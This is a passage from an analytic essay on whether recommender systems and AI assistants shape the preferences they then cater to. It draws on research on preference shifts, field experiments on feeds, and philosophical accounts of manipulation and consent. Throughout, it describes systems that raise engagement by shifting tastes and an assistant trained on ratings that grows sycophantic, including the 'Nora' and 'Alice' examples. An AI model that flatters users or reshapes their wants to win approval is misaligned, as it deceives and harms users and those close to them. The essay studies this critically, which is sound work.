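This looks like a scrupulously fair rule. But a topic's share of clicks depends on how often the system showed it as well as on how much the user likes it, so every round counts the same small preference again. The odds of a slot going to the topic grow by a factor of 12/10, or 1.2, each time:

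odds after n rounds = (0.10 / 0.90) × 1.2ⁿ

share of the feed = odds / (1 + odds)

| Rounds | Topic's share of the feed | Clicks per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.2 |
| 5 | 22% | 10.4 |
| 10 | 41% | 10.8 |
| 20 | 81% | 11.6 |

After 20 rounds, the topic fills four-fifths of the user's feed, even though they like it only slightly more than everything else. The company has gained between one and two clicks per hundred posts. Real feeds are messier, because people get bored and companies limit repetition. But a system that ranked posts only by expected clicks would fill the feed with the topic at once, because its click rate is 12 per cent and that of other posts is 10 per cent.

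To measure how much a ranking system amplifies content, a company needs to know what people would have seen without it. Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily users on an unpersonalised feed in time order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group as the baseline and found that in six of seven countries the ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left, an effect that did not require anyone's politics to change.

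Amplification can also change a whole debate without changing anyone's loyalties. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how a debate would look under a chronological feed in which users saw only leading accounts they had already retweeted. The estimated debate was consistently less segregated because users spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already knew.

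When a system only amplifies a taste the user already had, the company still decides how much the user sees. This matters little for the jazz listener but a great deal for a woman who would have read one article about dieting a week and now sees forty. Any harm comes mostly from the quantity, and she never signalled that she wanted that many.

### When the loop changes what people want

In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues assumed that users' tastes drift slightly towards recommended items they already like and away from the rest. They showed that even under this mild drift, without outside intervention, a user's preferences never settle and the recommendations become increasingly concentrated. The effect is stronger when the system chooses items less randomly, and the company controls that setting.

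They also tried a remedy on a large video service, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users saw fewer of these videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. The rise counts against a company's claim that it was only giving such users what they wanted. It does not show that anyone's taste had drifted, since the system may have been showing these users too many such videos from the start.

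A company can overlook this kind of drift because its calculations leave it out. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several co-authors from Meta, models a service that never recommends harmful material, although users can find it elsewhere. Suppose a user goes elsewhere 20 per cent of the time and picks something harmful 5 per cent of those times. The chance of harm is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. More appealing recommendations might mean she goes elsewhere only 10 per cent of the time, which would halve the chance of harm. Chee and colleagues prove that as long as tastes are fixed, recommending whatever she is most likely to click also minimises harm.

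Suppose the appealing recommendations also change her taste, so that when she does go elsewhere she picks something harmful 15 per cent of the time. The chance of harm becomes 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 per cent, which is higher than at the start. Chee and colleagues show that if designers ignore such changes in taste, even adding an explicit penalty for harm may leave the recommendations unchanged. A company that treats tastes as fixed has in effect built the second premise into its software, so its own analysis is likely to confirm that premise.

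Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a system that wrongly assumes people's tastes are fixed while its recommendations change them. Under certain conditions, it still learns what the population likes. But the more it repeats recommendations that have worked instead of trying others, the more it can polarise its users.

A system that looks further ahead may do more to change people's tastes, because users whose tastes are easy to satisfy engage more over time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. A short-sighted system maximised the next response, and a long-horizon system maximised engagement over the whole series. The researchers then scored the items users chose by their tastes at the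 time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| System | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement by showing users items they would have found worthless at the start. Adding a penalty reduced that engagement by about 30 per cent and kept users much closer to their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately simulated a world in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. The simulation shows that engagement can be highest when the second premise is false, so high engagement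 should not be accepted as proof of that premise.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

The best-known field experiments favour the companies. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a George Washington University institute, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with one of the researchers, adds that cutting reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either.

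These experiments tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm they have used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start. In the summer of 2023 they assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed. Switching off the ranked feed had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

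Part of the explanation, the researchers found, was that people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from those accounts.

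These follows matter more to the second premise than the shift in opinion does, because following an account is one of the most deliberate signals a user can give, and here the algorithm had helped produce it. A company could accurately say that the user asked for this content by following the account, but the user might never have done so without the earlier recommendations.

The shift in opinion was small and seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. The experiment found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility towards the other party. Users had also chosen their original settings themselves, so the two groups may differ in ways Gauthier and colleagues could not measure. Still, their result means that the null findings from 2020 support the defence less strongly than a defender would like, because turning an algorithm off is a poor way to find out what it did when it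 was first turned on.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in November 2025) reports another experiment on X. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Americans before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more for others. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-run trend in American partisan feeling.

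Most participants noticed nothing, and the reordering had no significant effect on their likes, reposts or time on the site. A company that watched only those figures would have missed the change in people's feelings about a party. But the experiment did not show that people also came to want more hostile posts. The follows on X are the closest any of these field experiments comes to showing that a system shaped its own signal.

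### Teachers, friends and books

A defender can still appeal to Hayek's point that wants are no worse for being learned from other people, such as teachers and friends. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) accept this for AI too in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, noting that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

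Hayek's point does not make the second premise true, though. A teacher who has given a boy a love of chess can defend this by saying that chess is good for him or that he wanted to learn, but not by saying that she only followed his interest. Likewise, a company that replies that everybody shapes preferences concedes that it shaped its users' preferences, so it must defend the change on its merits instead of pointing to the clicks that came afterwards.

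A feed is less likely to have some of those merits. A good teacher may count it a success when a pupil stops needing her, but a system trained only on engagement is rewarded only when the person comes back. Some of the tastes it encourages may still be good ones, and plenty of people have found a favourite band this way. Somebody therefore has to look at the particular change and ask whether the person can reasonably call it their own.

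### Which changes count as the person's own

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster proposed a way to tell whether the available options shaped a preference. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. He contrasted it with learning, in which people change their minds because they have tried the alternatives. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options return, so the fox would probably want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch.

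A judge could apply this check to a feed by restoring the range of topics a user saw at the beginning and waiting a few weeks. If her old interests come back, the feed had narrowed her taste by showing her fewer topics. If they do not, the result is harder to interpret, since a lasting taste can come from learning or from habit. The range also has to be fully restored. Turning off X's algorithm did not do this, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to follow.

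Some adaptive preferences are sensible. A pianist who gives up hope of a concert career and comes to love teaching may have lost nothing she would want back. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that whether an adaptive preference is good depends on how the person appraises it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also make the person's own view central. A meta-preference is a preference about one's preferences, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that gradually taught him to enjoy them would help him, but a penalty on all unusual shifts in taste would still apply. They add that people care about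 how their tastes change as well as what they become. They suggest that a system should ask people before changing their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see.

Asking users first is better than inferring consent from their clicks, though few people could predict how a year of videos will affect them. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could first shift people's meta-preferences and then get their approval for other changes to their preferences. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them.

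Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with how they have changed is not a reliable check, because the system may have influenced their answer too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turns out to satisfy her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and endorsing the result, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

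In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first conspiracy video scores −100 with him. But it converts him, and every later one scores +100. The total over three rounds is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they come in will convert him. Relying only on a person's original wishes is also a problem, because a therapy chatbot that did so would encourage the unhealthy thinking its client came in with.

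Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system would often have to do nothing. The strictest allows the system to change a person only in ways that every version of that person would prefer to having no system at all. That is a severe rule for an engineer, but a judge has the easier job of deciding afterwards whether a company may rely on a signal. If the earlier and the later person would both approve of the change and of how it came about, the company can fairly rely on the later clicks, even though it helped to produce them. If the two disagree, the later clicks cannot settle whether that reliance is fair, because they come from the later person, whose authority is in dispute.

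### Nora's eighth week

The assistant may have amplified Nora's anger, though it did not start her quarrel. To check, an investigator could put her questions to the same model many times with her stored memory and many times with an empty one. If it recommended a break nine times in ten with her memory and four times in ten without it, the memory would account for the difference. If newer versions of the model agreed more readily with everyone, the cause would be training, in which the company pooled Nora's ratings with those of many other users.

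A judge would need to read the conversations from first to last to find out whether the assistant helped produce her wish for a break. The judge would see who first proposed never speaking to him again, and whether she had begun to describe him in words the assistant used first. She might have asked how to calm things down in the first week and asked for permission to leave in the eighth. Once she stopped answering his calls, she also lost the main source of anything that might have changed her mind.

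If, in the first week, Nora wanted help staying on good terms with her brother, the company cannot defend the system's behaviour by citing the thumbs-ups she gave in the eighth week.

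## Testing for manipulation when no one intended it

Nobody at the company wanted Nora to lose touch with her brother or knew it was happening. Companies often make a point like this when they rely on the third premise, that giving people what they want by these means is not manipulation. They argue that manipulation is intentional, so a product that nobody aimed at Nora cannot have manipulated her.

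Whether the reasoning holds depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers still dispute. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the main definitions and the problem cases for each.

### The main definitions

A long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear example, although such messages almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. But requiring an influence to bypass reasoning entirely is too narrow. Hardly any everyday manipulation would qualify, because a woman whose friend is making her feel guilty still thinks about what to do. Counting every influence that works by something other than argument is too broad, since that would include frightening pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, and even wearing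 a suit to an interview.

Some manipulation even works through reason. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) describes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She does not care about it at all, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. She seems to be manipulating the voters even though every argument was sound.

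Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This definition fits many complaints about digital products, whose users rarely know why they are seeing one thing and not another, but it fits guilt trips badly. When a mother says with a sigh that she will just have to spend Christmas alone, her children know what she is doing, and they may still cancel their holiday.

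Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, adds a moral objection. If people can undo manipulation by noticing it, the natural remedy is to educate the victims, which takes attention away from the manipulators. Klenk also cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly change their decisions, so disclosure can remove the secrecy without much reducing the influence.

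In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a form of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello a false belief about his wife and makes him jealous without cause. But some people manipulate without trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. She could give in without believing anything false.

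Other philosophers, including Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, start from pressure of this kind. Their 1986 book is about informed consent, which many ethicists think manipulation can invalidate. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies a great deal. The view doesn't cover pure misdirection, where the victim feels no pressure, and most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

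In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas. He defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness, which for him included pressuring them. The definition is attractive for cases about lonely or anxious users. Klenk objects that people can exploit a weakness openly, as when a manager tells an employee that her career will suffer unless she goes along with his inappropriate wishes. That looks more like coercion than manipulation. The definition also leaves out the politician with the sound arguments, since caring about the environment is hardly a weakness.

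Noggle's 2025 book argues that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. A trick gives the victim a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets the victim to choose against their better judgement. If he is right, a product could manipulate users without giving them false information. A user who has had enough but keeps scrolling is making the second kind of mistake, so a feed that works by prolonging that scrolling could count as manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether his explanation of pressure will convince other philosophers.

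Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and then ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. This is good advice for a judge, who has to describe what a product did to a person, whatever the right word for it is.

### Looking for someone who meant it

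Most of these definitions assume that someone is trying to influence someone else. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating a friend by saying you had not meant to and had not realised you were doing it.

Baron requires little intent for manipulation. In her view, you manipulate people if you aim to get them to do what you want and are reckless about how you do it, even if you are unaware of that aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she feels have neglected her. The presents make them feel guilty, and as Manne describes the case, that seems to be the point of the presents, although Joan has no conscious wish to make anyone feel guilty.

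A company's defence may fail even on accounts of manipulation that require intent, because a product team can aim to raise usage and be reckless about how it does so. To rule this out, the company has to show that its staff took some care over their methods, not just that nobody meant any harm.

Often, though, it is hard to say whose state of mind counts. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, considers three candidates:

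- The company. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own. Its public statements are poor evidence, because it controls them carefully and they tend to be vague. Two philosophers have cited Google's advice to app developers on maximising revenue as proof of manipulative intent, but Graff replies that it shows nothing about how Google means to influence anyone.
- Its employees. A harm can be foreseeable to the company as a whole when no single employee could have foreseen it, and a person cannot intend what they could not foresee.
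- The algorithm. Whether software has intentions is so controversial that Graff advises critics of online influence not to rest their case on it.

Influence that leads someone to decide badly isn't always manipulative, so a test for manipulation can't simply replace intention with bad decision-making. Graff shows this with an example. A woman scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. The platform then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that users like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. She buys two tickets. If her friend Brandon, knowing nothing of her mood, had instead messaged to ask whether she would like to go to the concert, she might have decided just as badly, but he would not have manipulated her.

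A defender might also argue that some influence is unavoidable. A feed has to put something first, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. This reply succeeds when somebody chose an arrangement for its effect, but it leaves open what to say when an automated process made the choice.

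### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk defines manipulation with such cases in mind, as influence that is meant to be effective but whose method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. Revealing reasons means helping people see what counts for or against a choice, and Klenk allows that a picture or a show of feeling can do this as well as an argument can. If a recommender system displays content to hold people's attention rather than to help them decide what to buy or believe, Klenk says that whoever runs it is using it manipulatively.

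Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator may have no wish to mislead anyone and picks whatever works. The politician fits this description because she would have dropped her sound arguments if unsound ones had won more votes.

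Klenk also suggests how to apply the account to companies and machines, by asking about their function or purpose where it is doubtful that they have intentions. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* takes the same approach, explaining a system's influence by what the system optimises for. An investigator could compare the method a company chose with the others it had available. Suppose a company tried training its assistant on users' answers to a question, sent a week later, about whether the advice had helped. If it then went back to thumbs ratings because they led to higher usage, that would be good evidence of indifference.

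On Klenk's reading, whether influence is manipulative depends only on the influencer. Two companies' assistants might give identical replies, even though one company sincerely tried to build a good adviser and failed, while the other only ever wanted approval. By this standard, only the second company manipulates its users, though the users cannot tell the difference. The account is therefore better for assigning blame than for protecting people. It also depends on motives, and Klenk admits that he has not fully settled whose motives count in an organisation.

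Many harmless influences also qualify as manipulation under Klenk's definition. One example is a school cafeteria manager putting the salad at eye level because pupils will then eat more of it. Klenk accepts this, and says that whether manipulation is wrong depends on the setting. A critic who uses the definition against a company must therefore also argue that the setting called for a better kind of influence. This is easy enough to argue for an assistant that people ask for advice, since someone asking for advice is asking for reasons.

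### Behaviour that survives because it works

The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors proposed a different replacement for intention in their 2022 paper "Manipulative Machines". As Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises it, a behaviour counts as manipulation if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour occurs.

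In their example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that will interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that urge insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, and others are repelled but cannot stop watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen. Still, the algorithm shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

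The same article uses the story of Daniel, three months sober, to show what the test leaves out. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The sight of the stranger bypasses his reasoning, but its effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way. Brandon's message passes for the same reason, because he would have sent it whatever mood his friend was in.

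The Pepp test bears most directly on the claim that a system only responded. A trained system also changes how it responds, depending on how people reacted to its earlier responses. The claim leaves this out, which makes the system sound like a vending machine, whose maker fixed its response to each button in advance.

In a simple model, an assistant starts out agreeing with half of the people who ask about a quarrel and urging caution on the other half. Users approve of 60 per cent of the agreeing replies and 40 per cent of the cautious ones. If training compounds this preference, as the feed did with a slightly favoured topic, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, each round, and after five rounds the assistant agrees 88 per cent of the time. In a second run, users like both kinds of reply equally, and the share stays at 50 per cent. The two runs differ only in how users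 react, so those reactions account for the whole increase.

When a company says that its system only followed what users rewarded, it is saying that certain replies became common because of their effect on users. That nearly meets the second half of the Pepp test. The more faithfully the system followed the signals, the stronger this part of the case against it becomes. It also doesn't help the company that most of the ratings came from other people, because the test, as Graff quotes it, covers a behaviour's tendency to influence the person concerned or others relevantly like them.

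However, the test has to identify the right effect. The company in Nora's case recorded thumbs ratings, which did not show whether she was still speaking to her brother. Training could therefore have favoured agreement because it pleases people, but not because it separates them from their families. If the assistant manipulated Nora, it manipulated her into feeling that she was right, and the break with her brother was a side effect. The company may still be responsible for that side effect, as a reckless driver is responsible for a crash he did not intend.

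The first half of the test keeps it from catching every successful teacher and product, because it applies only when something bypasses people's judgement. A teacher keeps the jokes that hold a class's attention, and a baker keeps the loaf that sells. In both cases the effect on people explains why the behaviour continues. But people buy the loaf because it tastes good, which is a reason to buy bread, so nothing has bypassed their judgement. Similarly, the horror fan's film service keeps recommending horror because he watches it, but it isn't manipulating him, because enjoyment is a good reason to watch a film.

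This answer works, but it depends entirely on the idea of bypassing reason, which proved hard to define. A teacher who lavishes praise on a lazy pupil because praise gets the homework done is a borderline case. The Pepp test replaces the search for an intention with something easier to investigate, but it still requires judging which influences respect a person's reasoning.

Graff raises a more practical difficulty. Applying the test requires explaining a system's behaviour, and it is often impossible to explain what a complex self-learning algorithm produces. Graff thinks this should not excuse a company from blame.

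This difficulty is more serious for a single reply than for a general tendency. No one may be able to say why the assistant agreed with Nora on a particular Tuesday. But biologists can explain why flowers are bright by pointing to the insects they attract, without tracing every gene involved. Similarly, a company could train one version of a model with the thumbs ratings and another without them, then compare how often each agrees with users. The experiment is expensive, and outsiders usually lack the data to run it, so the test depends heavily on the company's cooperation.

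### Predictable risks to autonomy

Graff avoids the problem by leaving open whether the influence should count as manipulation. On this view, online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. The view is modelled on negligence. For example, a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants has wronged them whatever it intended.

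Autonomy here means being in charge of one's own life, and Graff gives it two conditions. People must be able to act for good reasons, which fake news prevents by presenting falsehoods as reasons. Their decisions must also fit reasonably well with their own commitments and plans. Suppose a woman has decided to spend her free evenings learning French, but her feed keeps tempting her to go out. She may have a decent reason each time, but if she goes out week after week, her evenings no longer have much to do with what she decided.

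Both conditions are matters of degree. Graff's complaint is that a platform leaves its users substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Testing this requires a comparison with ordinary life, which may support autonomy less than critics assume. If Nora had taken her quarrel to her best friend every evening, the friend might have sided with her every time. Graff answers that algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that day-to-day interactions do not. This is plausible, but Graff offers mostly illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

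The view also doesn't establish whether a particular person lost control of a decision. Graff compares platforms to someone who exposes people to asbestos and is at fault even if we never learn which of them will fall ill. This helps a regulator, who can act without proving that any particular user was affected. But a judge could find that the company took an unacceptable risk with its users and still not know whether Nora's decision was her own.

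### Verdicts on Nora's assistant

The accounts divide over Nora's case as follows.

| Account | Did the assistant or company manipulate Nora? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, on a strict reading | She read the replies and thought about them for two months |
| Hidden influence | Probably not | She could see that it agreed with her, and nobody set out to hide why |
| Trickery | No | Nobody tried to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion |
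| Pressure | No | Ignoring the advice would have cost her nothing |
| Exploiting weakness | Not on the known facts | Nothing yet shows that she had a weakness the assistant played on |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on the company's aim | Yes if it used ratings only to win approval; no if it used them in a sincere attempt to give users good reasons |
| Pepp test | Yes, if agreement alone earned the ratings | Training then favoured replies for an effect that bypassed users' judgement |
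| Risk to autonomy (Graff) | Leaves the word open | The company acted wrongly if the risk was predictable and it could have avoided it |

The hidden-influence account favours the company, but less clearly than the others that do. Flattery is not hidden from the person who receives it, and Nora even reworded her questions to get a different answer. But she could not easily see that earlier ratings, including her own, had made the assistant more likely to agree. A supporter of the account might say that this is hidden enough to count as manipulation, but Graff notes that Susser and his co-authors require the hiding to be intentional. And if secrecy were the whole problem, the company could solve it with a notice saying that the assistant learns to please its users, even though Nora would still get the same advice.

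The Pepp verdict depends on whether users were rewarding agreement itself or the reasons given for it, which researchers could test. They could take a few hundred replies that told users they were right and write a second version of each, keeping the agreement but removing the reasons. If users rated the two versions about equally, they had been giving thumbs-ups for agreement alone. If they rated the versions without reasons much lower, they had been rewarding the reasons, and the company could fairly say that its training had respected their judgement.

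Even a clear finding of manipulation would not show that the company acted wrongly overall. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be justified, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. A company could try to defend its product this way, but it would have to abandon the third premise and argue that the manipulation did some good that honest advice could not. That would be hard to argue in Nora's case, because on some evenings the assistant had already suggested that she wait or asked how her brother might see it.

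## Testing whether the user consented

Even if a judge accepts that the company did not manipulate Nora, the defence still needs its fourth premise, that a competent person who acts as she did has accepted the result. This premise rests on the maxim Feinberg started from, that nobody wrongs a person who consents (*volenti non fit injuria*). Nora typed every question herself, so the company may argue that she cannot complain about the answers.

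Schaber (2020), in *The Volenti Maxim*, argues that valid consent releases other people only from duties that depend on consent, so the maxim covers less than it seems to. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who borrows a friend's car to catch a flight. Because the owner has agreed, the borrower does not violate the owner's right to the car, but taking it may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car. The company could likewise cite Nora's consent against a complaint that it influenced her without permission, but not against a complaint from her brother, who agreed to nothing.

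### What valid consent requires

Philosophers argue about the details of consent but broadly agree on the conditions. A person must be competent to make the choice, know the crucial facts and choose freely. They must agree to something definite, and in most settings they must be able to change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that people who join a medical study may leave it at any point. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) adds that the person must intend to give consent as well as to perform the act, a condition that matters a good deal for software.

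Courts mostly treat consent as all or nothing, as Levinson and Pozen (2026) observe in *Disconsents*. But people can be misled, frightened or drunk to different degrees, and their consent deserves less respect the more they are. Feinberg's sliding scale requires more fully voluntary consent when more is at stake, so a user should have to do more than tap a button to accept months of advice about whether to stay in touch with a brother.

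Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that to consent, a person needs to understand only three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party wants permission to do. For example, a patient can consent to a blood test without knowing much about needles, but not if he thinks that "drawing" his blood means sketching it. This standard is good for companies, because users can meet it without understanding machine learning.

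### From a signal to permission

A thumbs-up often fails even this modest test. When Nora gives one, the company may do any of the following:

- record that she liked this reply
- store the rating with her conversation
- infer that she prefers agreement in general
- use that inference to shape its answers to her later questions
- train a model that answers other people.

She plainly accepted the reply she had just read. Whether she accepted anything more depends on what she thought the button did, and many people probably treat it like a restaurant comment card.

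Philosophers still debate how to determine which actions a person's consent permits, as Dougherty (2021) notes in *Consent*. Millum and Bromwich answer that it depends on what the two parties have successfully communicated. In their example, Vincent lets a doctor put a needle in his arm. He pictures the thin kind that nurses use for blood tests, but she means a much larger one for taking muscle tissue. He has permitted the large one, even though it horrifies him, if he took her to be asking about medical needles in general, but not if he took her to mean the thin kind.

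This reasoning can help or hurt a company. Suppose a user clicks a button to let an assistant "learn from your feedback". She has permitted the assistant to agree with her more often if she took this to cover any change her ratings might prompt, even if she never pictured that particular change, but not if she thought it meant only shorter answers and fewer bullet points. The company can find out which reading is common by asking a sample of users what they think the button does.

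A company might say that most users would have agreed if asked. Doctors rely on presumed consent when a patient is unconscious, but a company can ask its users. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father doesn't want his son to be a thief, so he silently consents. In Renzo's view, the son has not stolen, but he has shown disrespect by not asking and may owe an apology or an explanation. Millum and Bromwich hold that consent requires communication, so on their account the father has not consented. Even on Renzo's more generous view, a company that never asked has treated its users disrespectfully.

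### Ordering "the usual"

People often consent without explicitly saying so. A regular customer at a café says "the usual", or just nods, and the owner starts making a flat white. A patient sees the nurse's needle and holds out her arm. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, adds that people at a meeting can consent to a proposal by staying silent when the chair asks for objections. Requiring a signed form in these cases would be absurd, and a video feed that asked permission before every clip would be unusable.

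The examples work because both sides know what the conduct means and refusing is easy. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, silence or inaction counts as consent only when the person faces a clear choice and nobody coerces them. Some people's use of feeds meets this standard. Many people like cooking videos to get more of them, and their likes are about as clear a request as ordering the usual.

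But the café customer has agreed to a familiar drink. Suppose the owner notices that he comes back sooner after a stronger coffee, and so makes his coffee a little stronger each week. A year later he is drinking four shots and sleeping badly, although he still asks for "the usual" every morning. He consented to the coffee he knew about, but not to the increases in strength.

### Four ways to claim consent

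A company may point to any of four things as evidence that a user consented to a change like the one in Nora's assistant.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The user could have read the conditions | Whether she knew them, or could refuse them and keep the product |
| A personalisation setting | She wanted the product to adapt to her | Which kinds of adaptation she had in mind |
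| Continued use | She preferred staying to leaving | Whether she knew that anything had changed |
| An explicit request | She wanted this kind of reply when she asked | How long the request lasts and what else it covers |

Terms of service are the weakest of these, because hardly anyone reads them. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) cites research in which only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. Making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 1 per cent. Another study he cites estimated that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year. Skipping them is therefore sensible. Levinson and Pozen explain that the law tolerates such weak agreement because digital business needs so many consents, which creates strong pressure to lower the standard for each one.

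A personalisation setting can be much better evidence if the user turned it on herself. If the company switched it on in advance, the user's failure to switch it off may show only that she never found it. Under European data protection law, a box that the company has already ticked does not count as consent. The wording of the setting matters too. An honest label for what happened to Nora would be "Answers may come to agree with you more often, whether or not you are right." Few companies would write that and few users would choose it, which suggests that ordinary consent to personalisation doesn't cover this effect.

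David Hume, whom Hyams quotes, made the classic argument against treating continued use as consent. Responding to the claim that a poor man consents to his government by not emigrating, Hume said one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not leaping into the ocean. Leaving a chatbot is much easier, so users usually have a real choice. They are more likely to lack knowledge. A user who stays does not thereby consent to a change that nobody has mentioned, just as Reddit users who went on posting did not consent to an AI persuasion experiment that researchers had hidden from them.

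Legal scholars disagree about what to do with such weak consent. In *Consent as a Free Pass*, Bietti (2019) argues that it cannot reasonably change people's moral rights. Lemley reports in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning the consent-based approach "in droves". In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer agree that current methods do not obtain actual consent, but argue that most critics have neither settled on a defensible theory of consent nor looked hard enough at better ways of obtaining it.

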